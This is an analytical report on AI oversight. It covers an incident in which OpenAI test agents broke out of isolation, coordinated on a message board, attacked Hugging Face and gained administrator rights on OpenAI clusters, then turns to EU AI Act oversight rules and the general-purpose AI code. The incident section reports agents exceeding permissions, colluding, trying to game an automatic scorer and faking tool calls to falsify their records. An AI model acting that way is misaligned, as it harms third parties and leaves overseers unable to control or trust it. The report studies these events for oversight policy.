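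OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until nine days after it began, nearly eight weeks after the message board was first seen. Hugging Face noticed the intruder and shut it out within about two and a half days, even though it did not know that anyone was running such a test.

### The power to stop the agents

The response to the alert of 27 June is the clearest failure of oversight. The responders had traced the warning to the right evaluation, could have had the run stopped and knew that agents were using a message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for the next incident did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered, although two groups of OpenAI's staff had by then seen agents using it.

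Stopping that run might not have been enough, however. After the July outage, OpenAI closed the weakness it knew about, and the rebuild wiped the message board, but within about a day of the restart, agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. The sighting in late May was probably the better opportunity, because OpenAI was still training research models. It later found that training had rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings, and that they did this more often as one of the training runs went on. Someone who understood the May sighting could have changed the training, but by July the agents had already learned this behavior.

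Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could turn them off. After losing access on 13 July, agents went on attacking OpenAI's internal network, and by 19 July some had gained full administrator rights over one of its research clusters.

OpenAI had no single way to shut down all the models involved. It stopped active ExploitGym runs shortly after investigating the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 29 July they found another version still in use and shut that down too. The attack had already weakened considerably early on 12 July, before anyone knowingly intervened, when many of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The outside investigators suspect that an external process killed them, but do not know what it was.

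OpenAI also did not run chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations, though it already used them on many of its training runs and on most internal coding agents. These monitors are AI systems that check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tuned its monitors to this kind of behaviour while investigating it, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would handle new kinds of behaviour. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did so effectively in June.

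OpenAI's new procedure addresses that weakness more directly. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and it paused some of its training while it made these changes.

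People could not have followed the attack unaided. An AI-assisted alarm system first flagged the compromise, and Hugging Face recovered more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. When its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the requests. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers and finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

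### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

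They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests, joined the attack on Hugging Face. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack began quickly took part.

Early accounts said the agents were searching for answers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents wanted to cheat on the evaluation and had inferred that the company might host its solutions. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to cheat, but conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.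 These investigators had more evidence than Hugging Face, which could see only what the agents did to its systems, because they could also read the agents' reasons.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents had found a universal cheat within four hours, so they already had the answers. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore looked for a way to make their cheating appear legitimate, and hoped that records held by Hugging Face would help. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier for full marks.

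Nothing in the transcripts suggests that the agents set out to escape or to harm anyone. Their behavior is still a real example of the instrumental convergence that Dung's argument relies on, since a trivial goal led them to collect credentials, internet access and administrator rights. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered whatever might be useful to the group. The example is limited because the agents were in a test with reduced safeguards, and the investigators' findings don't suggest that they fought to stay running. In some experiments, agents risked failing their own tasks, or crashed their own runs, to gain information for the others.

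Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. A few refused. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as permission. The agents had developed a system of holds, vetoes and approvals, and sometimes used it sensibly, but no human took part in it. In one case, an agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

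### How far the evidence can be trusted

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not a person. However, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both accounts can be true only if the transcripts given to the investigators differ from those logs, or if the two teams counted different things. This matters because any oversight after the event depends on records that the overseen system cannot alter.

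The investigators had so much material that they also had to rely on AI. Most of their analysis came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that the model made errors, might have misled them without their noticing, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying.

OpenAI also set the terms of the inquiry. It chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have access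 like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not grant it.

That criticism is strongest on human oversight. The inquiry's scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company handled the warnings. The account of who at OpenAI saw what, and when, therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's own reports. In them, OpenAI is fairly candid about its mistakes but does not explain why the responders let the June run continue.

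### Misaligned agents or poor security?

The UN panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that together could lead to loss of control, and that all three had now come together in a real system:

- **A misaligned goal.** The agents were trying to get a passing score by cheating, against explicit instructions to use only the intended flaw.
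- **The capability to pursue it.** They could find unknown software flaws, share what they learned and divide up the work.
- **An environment that allows it.** They had shared software through which they could communicate, very large budgets for some runs, and no monitor reading their reasoning.

Removing any one of the conditions would probably have prevented the attack, so they make a useful checklist. They are less useful for predicting attacks, because most capable agents with a flawed goal and a weak sandbox will do something much less dramatic.

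Another reading treats the third condition as by far the most important. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, emphasises the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance and the warning signs it missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes much the same point. On this view, OpenAI ran a dangerous test without its best monitors, ignored an alarm and restarted two days after discovering a serious compromise. It also holds that better practice would have prevented the damage, regardless of the agents' goals.

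The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts much of this. It calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident. But it is more concerned that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and then hide what they did. If so, safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. OpenAI also rejects a purely technical explanation and, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

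The security interpretation explains well why the attack succeeded and went unnoticed for so long, but not why hundreds of agents attempted it. The evidence from training is hard to dismiss as an explanation for those attempts. The panel's warning about the future goes beyond what happened in the incident. The agents planned around a safeguard, but it was an imaginary check by an automatic scorer, and they left their reasoning visible, so ordinary monitoring would probably have caught them.

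OpenAI's later experiments offer some support to both sides. In some tests, a fairly ordinary measure, running the models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get, reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, even a rare behaviour will turn up somewhere, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

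The panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control, and it says that stopping these agents does not guarantee that more capable ones can be stopped. The brief reviews practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but makes no recommendations. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last warning shot.

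### Who finds out

A smaller incident of this kind also occurred in 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The evaluators discovered the problem themselves but, like OpenAI, noticed it late. Wijk and colleagues also note reports of other companies' agents improvising message boards, so the behaviour is not limited to one research model.

The panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff saw most of the early signs, but Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to recognise an attack. For a week, each company held evidence the other lacked. OpenAI knew that its agents had misused its internal systems, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. When Hugging Face published its warning on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but still could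 not say whose agents were responsible.

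## The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement and the experiments on human overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. Article 14 obliges companies to build certain systems so that people can understand, question and stop them. It mainly concerns decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and medical care. In experiments, people with the power to overrule an AI system have often accepted its mistakes. OpenAI met a similar difficulty in June 2026, when responders who could have had a test stopped saw no reason to do so.

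### What the law requires

Article 14 covers only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The rest are systems for use in eight areas listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit, education, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. A company cannot avoid the rules just by having a person sign off on each result. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the test in the European Commission's draft guidance is how much a system actually influences employment decisions, whoever formally makes them.

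The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

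The provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
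- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Overriding and stopping are forms of control, while the other abilities are forms of oversight. The wording on automation bias is rather weak. A provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual makes overseers "aware" of the bias, but people who know about a bias can still have it. The provider also can't control many of its causes, such as a manager's order to clear 200 applications by Friday.

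Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Two people who each miss 20% of false matches would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but up to 20% if the same convincing images misled them both. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

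*Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend that use and tell the provider and the authorities. However, deployers remain free to organise their own resources, and Article 26 sets no minimum number of overseers or amount of time for each case.

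### A hiring system from design to complaint

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use a hypothetical hiring system to show how these duties would work in practice. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. The system transcribes the answers, and a module trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English. A good applicant may get a low score because the system transcribed her answers incorrectly.

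Suppose a provider first sells this system in 2028 and an employer buys it. The provider has to explain the weakness and help overseers notice it. In Gaube and colleagues' design, the hiring manager has a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors, and she can ignore a score and assess the interview herself. A technician watches for shifts in different groups' scores and can switch the scoring off. Compliance officers decide whether the problems the others report amount to unfairness.

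The employer trains the manager, gives her authority to disregard scores, and tells applicants that it uses the system. An applicant with a strong accent and a cheap microphone then scores 38%. The manager sees the warning, but she has 300 applicants and two days, so she invites the 20 people with the highest scores. The applicant who scored 38% complains.

Under Article 86 of the Act, someone whom such a decision significantly harms can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role in it. The employer's logs may show that the warning appeared and that nobody opened the recording. EU data protection law also restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out that regulators do not accept a token review and want a reviewer who can change the outcome and knows enough to assess the whole case. This employer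 would struggle to show that it had one. But Article 14 governs how companies design systems and does not entitle the applicant to a new decision, so she would have to rely on data protection or discrimination law to get her interview reconsidered.

It is also unclear who failed, because both the provider and the employer could claim to have complied. The provider supplied a warning, and the employer appointed a trained manager with the right powers. The manager may take the blame for a mistake that her workload made likely. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats in this way. When they documented the roles in the hiring case, they also found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem for the other to handle.

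### The postponement and the missing standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them days before many were due to begin. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

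Many older systems will remain exempt for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the hiring system's provider had first sold it in November 2027 and left the design alone, Article 14 would not have applied to the rejected applicant's case. Systems meant for public authorities must comply even if their design stays the same, by August 2030 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

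The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. "Effectively" is a vague word, and the standards are supposed to give providers something more definite to follow. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities will presume the provider has met the obligations the standard covers.

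The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft is not specific to any sector, so the same text must work for both hiring software and medical scanners.

Related standards give a rough idea of when the oversight standard will appear. The draft on risk management went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for the end of March 2027, nearly 11 months later, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2025) gives a gap of 15 months for the draft on quality management. If the oversight standard takes 11 to 15 months from August 2026, it will appear between about July and November 2027. If it appears in November, providers of hiring systems would have less than a month to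 apply it, and publication in the Official Journal would still have to follow. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards, so some providers may have to decide for themselves what effective oversight means.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, made the first full case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all of them depended on people being able to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and know when to override it, which experiments showed people did poorly. He concluded that oversight policies could do harm, because they gave governments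 a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the results.

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, later tested oversight on the kind of people who would have to provide it. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair. The participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

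Participants made less biased decisions with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, they said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. The experiment did not test the warnings, group statistics and special training that a provider might supply under Article 14, so it does not show that such measures would fail. It suggests, however, that improving the system can do more to reduce bias than adding a person to check it. This is consistent with the Act, which uses oversight to address the risks that remain after its other requirements have been applied.

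Explanations may not help overseers much either. Cecil and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments on personnel selection with about 1,400 students and human resources employees. Incorrect advice made people's decisions worse, and explaining the advice with charts or heatmaps made little difference. Explanations can also make a bad recommendation seem well reasoned. These findings are a problem for Article 14, which lists interpretation tools as one way for overseers to understand a system's output.

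De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found more encouraging evidence at an American child welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. The call workers were more likely to depart from a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. They were experienced and had their own information from the calls and the families' records. The manager in the hiring example could also have had her own information, but only if she had had time to watch the recordings.

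The most useful general evidence is a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI system at the task, and to worsen results when the system was better. A human check is therefore most likely to improve decisions where the system is relatively weak. When a system outperforms its overseers, the check may still be worth having if it catches rare and terrible errors, but they will probably also replace some good decisions with bad ones.

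### The oversight paradox

The World Economic Forum's article uses the term "oversight paradox" for the way AI can weaken the skills people need to oversee it. As a system improves, people give it more of the work and get less practice at making the judgements they are supposed to check. In the article's example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them may gradually lose the ability to notice what a draft has left out.

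In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to handle the unusual situations that the machine cannot, while depriving them of the routine practice that would prepare them. In a recent example from endoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the colon. Doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

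Overseers can also become less attentive without losing skill. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about a draft of the Act, notes that people come to trust accurate systems and are then less likely to notice their failures. A hiring manager who has checked 500 scores without finding a mistake has little reason to check the next one closely.

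The World Economic Forum's article concludes from this that better AI can make oversight weaker. That may be true, but decisions can improve even when oversight weakens. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its overseer catches half of the errors, so 5% of decisions end up wrong. If an improved system is wrong in only 1% of cases, and the overseer becomes careless and catches only a tenth of the errors, 0.9% of decisions end up wrong and applicants are better off.

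The loss of skill matters most when a system that has worked well for years suddenly starts making more errors. If the employer starts to recruit for a new kind of job, for example, the system's error rate may return to 10%. An overseer who still catches only a tenth of the errors would then leave 9% of decisions wrong, nearly twice as many as under the original system.

### Better overseers and better tests

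One reply to this evidence is to train people. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that current regulations assume people can oversee AI but provide no way to develop that ability. They want schools, professional courses and adult education to teach it, along with ethical judgement and the habit of pausing before acting. Their argument is theoretical, with no data on whether such teaching makes people better at catching errors. The World Economic Forum's article proposes, more specifically, that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. A hiring manager could assess every tenth interview before seeing the AI system's score. This would keep her in practice and show how often she and the system disagreed, though the employer would have to pay for the time.

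Better design could also help. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the right information reaches overseers, they can notice it, and they interpret it correctly. To intervene, overseers must then be able to act and have a feasible action to take. Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. The manager in the example received the warning and understood it, so a clearer warning would not have helped. She needed more time, or a rule that a person must watch any interview with a badly flawed transcript.

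Others would rely less on the individual overseer. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify doing so and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Because overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, the legal scholar Johann Laux (2024) recommends safeguards such as collective decisions and limited terms of office. Gaube and colleagues' technician and compliance officers serve a similar purpose. A manager who sees one applicant at a time may never notice that people with foreign accents score eight points lower on average, but a technician with the figures for 5,000 applicants could.

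All of these proposals need a way to tell whether oversight works. Gaube and colleagues define its effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, which at least makes it measurable. In the hiring example, the employer could secretly add recordings in which actors give excellent answers over bad audio, and count how often the manager corrects a low score. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using scanner software that inserts images of weapons among the real bags.

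Such tests cost money and have to reflect the conditions of each workplace. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may not show whether oversight is effective, and experiments that demand much more time and expertise. It is also hard to know when to repeat a test, since an overseer who passes may be out of practice months later. Regulators will be tempted to use checklists because an inspector can quickly confirm that a system has a stop button.

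*Keeping an Eye on AI* does not settle this. It grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, whose report is titled *Challenges of Human Oversight*. The participants produced a template on which organisations can record who monitors a system, what they see and how they can intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but they filled it in themselves. They found that it exposed gaps in responsibility, but did not show that it reduced harm. They also leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight is impossible. On a strict reading of Article 14, a provider may not sell a high-risk system that people cannot effectively oversee, but it is not yet clear whether any regulator will enforce it that way.

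### Agents that act faster than people can review

Most of the research described above concerns systems that produce a score or recommendation for a person to accept or reject. Article 14's power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output also suits such systems best. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees a result. An agent running the whole hiring process might search for candidates, write to them, schedule interviews and email rejections to 300 people before the manager looked at the shortlist.

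Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. Claude found popular drinks and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and by the end of the month it had lost money. A supervisor could have approved each discount as harmless, because the failure was in the pattern of discounts.

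Requiring approval for every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent, and the supervisor would soon start clicking "approve" without reading. A stop button is more useful, but someone has to know when to press it, and it may be hard to say what a "safe state" is for an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database.

Article 14 leaves some room to deal with this. The oversight measures it requires must match a system's level of autonomy, and the provider may build them in beforehand. A provider could, for instance, prevent a hiring agent from sending any rejection until a person has reviewed a sample of its decisions, or make it pause after 50 messages. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact, and say such systems may need guardrails that engineers set before deployment. It is uncertain whether a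 court would regard such limits as human oversight, since nobody is watching when they take effect.

The larger gap is in the Act's scope. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because that classification depends largely on intended use. A general office assistant with access to email and a terminal may fall outside Article 14, however much damage it could do. If an employer turns that assistant into a hiring tool, the employer may become the provider under Article 25 and be responsible for the design of a system it did not build. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 probably would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even if OpenAI had been testing them in Europe. The Act addresses such dangers mainly through its separate rules for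 developers of general-purpose models.

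## The EU code of practice on general-purpose AI, written with about a thousand participants

The AI Act leaves most of the detail of its rules for general-purpose models to a code of practice. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. It does not define an adequate test or an acceptable risk, which lawmakers left to the code. Article 56 gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the job of getting the code written. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, of which only the last deals with loss of control.

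### Who held the pen

In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote what became the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the one on companies' internal governance.

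The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the code, and the other participants commented on it. According to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a consultation had already brought in nearly 430 submissions, and participants and observers in the code's plenary had until 28 November to send written comments. Two more drafts followed. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants until 30 March 2025 to answer a survey. *Will the General Purpose AI Code of Practice Create Safer AI Models* counts over 1,000 contributors from universities, companies and civil society. That figure includes everyone who gave input on any chapter, so it does not show how many had views on loss of control.

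The process was more than an ordinary public consultation because neither officials nor companies wrote the code. But most of the roughly one thousand participants could only comment, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, still had to find the finished text adequate.

Developers also had their own way to give feedback. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* both list a survey, working group meetings and "provider workshops" for developers. Article 56 of the Act points towards this arrangement, since it lets the AI Office invite developers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process".

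### An if-then rule, from first draft to final text

The rule linking a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs, which applies to loss of control, shows how the text changed. In the first draft's statement of principles, the chairs suggested an if-then form, in which a model with capability X must have safeguards Y, guided by key performance indicators Z. They wanted indicators that were specific and hard to circumvent, and suggested attaching many of them to severe risks. They also wanted stricter measures where severe harm was possible but uncertain, as it is with loss of control.

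The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), keeps the if-then form. A developer must divide each major risk into tiers and describe the safeguards it will need when a model reaches each tier. However, the developer chooses both the tiers and the safeguards, and the code no longer includes the performance indicators.

It is hard to tell who brought this about. The chairs said feedback on the first draft had led to "substantial changes", but this does not show whether a company or a campaign group was behind a particular one. The explanation may also be more innocent. The chairs admitted in the first draft that they had not had time to work out detailed proposals, and in the third they concentrated on streamlining and simplifying the text. They may have found no indicator of, for example, a model's willingness to evade its overseers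 that would still make sense for the next generation of models.

Protection for whistleblowers became weaker too. It was a separate measure in the first draft, but the final chapter lists not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel because existing legal protections were limited. The office has since introduced a whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

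Other measures in the first draft were weakened less. Assessment by independent experts, for example, remains in the final text in a fairly demanding form.

### What a developer must do about loss of control

The chapter names four risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the procedure as a cycle that the developer repeats until it has reduced every risk to an acceptable level.

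The code defines loss of control as losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues note that this includes temporary losses. But the definition doesn't cover passive loss of control well, since a benefits agency whose staff have forgotten how to pay claims by hand can still shut down its AI system.

An appendix to the code lists possible sources of risk, including a model's ability to tell when it is being tested or to evade human oversight, and a tendency to collude with other AI models. Collusion was on the list a year before OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a message board.

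A developer that wants to release a new agent must gather outside evidence about the risk, test the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. The estimate can be as loose as "moderate". Uuk and colleagues found the experimental evidence limited, so a figure such as 0.3% would suggest a precision that nobody has. A loose estimate is therefore reasonable, but it is also very hard to prove wrong.

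The developer must then set tiers for loss of control, though it may use other criteria for some other risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be beyond the model's present abilities. For example, the developer might decide that it needs round-the-clock monitoring once a model copies itself to an outside server in 10% of test attempts. It must also leave a safety margin, so it might act at 5%. A competitor could set its tier at 50%, and both could claim to be following the code as long as each had written a justification.

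The code requires testers to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and it considers 20 business days an appropriate minimum for testing most risks. Testers must try to prevent the model from deceiving them, for instance by deliberately doing badly on the tests. The results must also hold outside the test environment, a standard that no study in Uuk and colleagues' review fully met. The code's glossary makes this requirement easier to meet by allowing developers to document how their tests differ from real use, which is useful to readers but doesn't make the results more realistic.

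Before release, the developer must bring in qualified outside evaluators who do not depend on it financially and whose conclusions it does not control. It can skip this step if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it looked for evaluators early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, further evaluators should get free access. The developer may not punish them for publishing what they find, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. METR and Redwood Research had less freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the code leaves incident investigations to the developer.

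The security rules treat the model itself as a possible "insider threat", like a spy or a disgruntled employee. Among other things, they call for sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems.

The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, and may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds that they are. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or recall it as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It sends the AI Office a report with its reasons, the conditions under which they would no longer hold, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. But the report is due only by the day of release, and the office can accept an interim version and wait another 15 business days for the rest. The developer therefore doesn't need the office's approval to release a model, unlike an aircraft manufacturer,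 which needs a regulator's approval before its aircraft can fly.

The chapter has surprisingly little on how people would direct, modify or shut down a model that had begun to resist them. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first, but not an off-switch. Article 14 has weaknesses, but it does require that a person be able to halt a high-risk system.

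If something goes wrong, the developer has to send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time:

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 |

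The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI found out on 20 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. The nearly eight weeks in which its staff saw early signs but did not connect them would not have counted. The code requires developers to look for incidents and to keep records before one occurs, but if a company misses an incident because of poor monitoring, the deadline does not start.

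### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in some other way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

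Most of the 21 matter little for loss of control, because the safety chapter concerns only the developers of the most advanced models. The chairs wrote it assuming there would be about 5 to 15 such developers. They warned, however, that the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that hundreds of models might pass within a few years. If the Commission does not adjust it, rules meant for a few companies will apply to many that are far from the frontier.

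Articles 53 and 55 bind Meta as much as OpenAI, because signing the code does not change a company's duties. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to make their own case. The Commission says this gives signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But by the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it offers less protection than the presumption of conformity that comes with an official EU standard.

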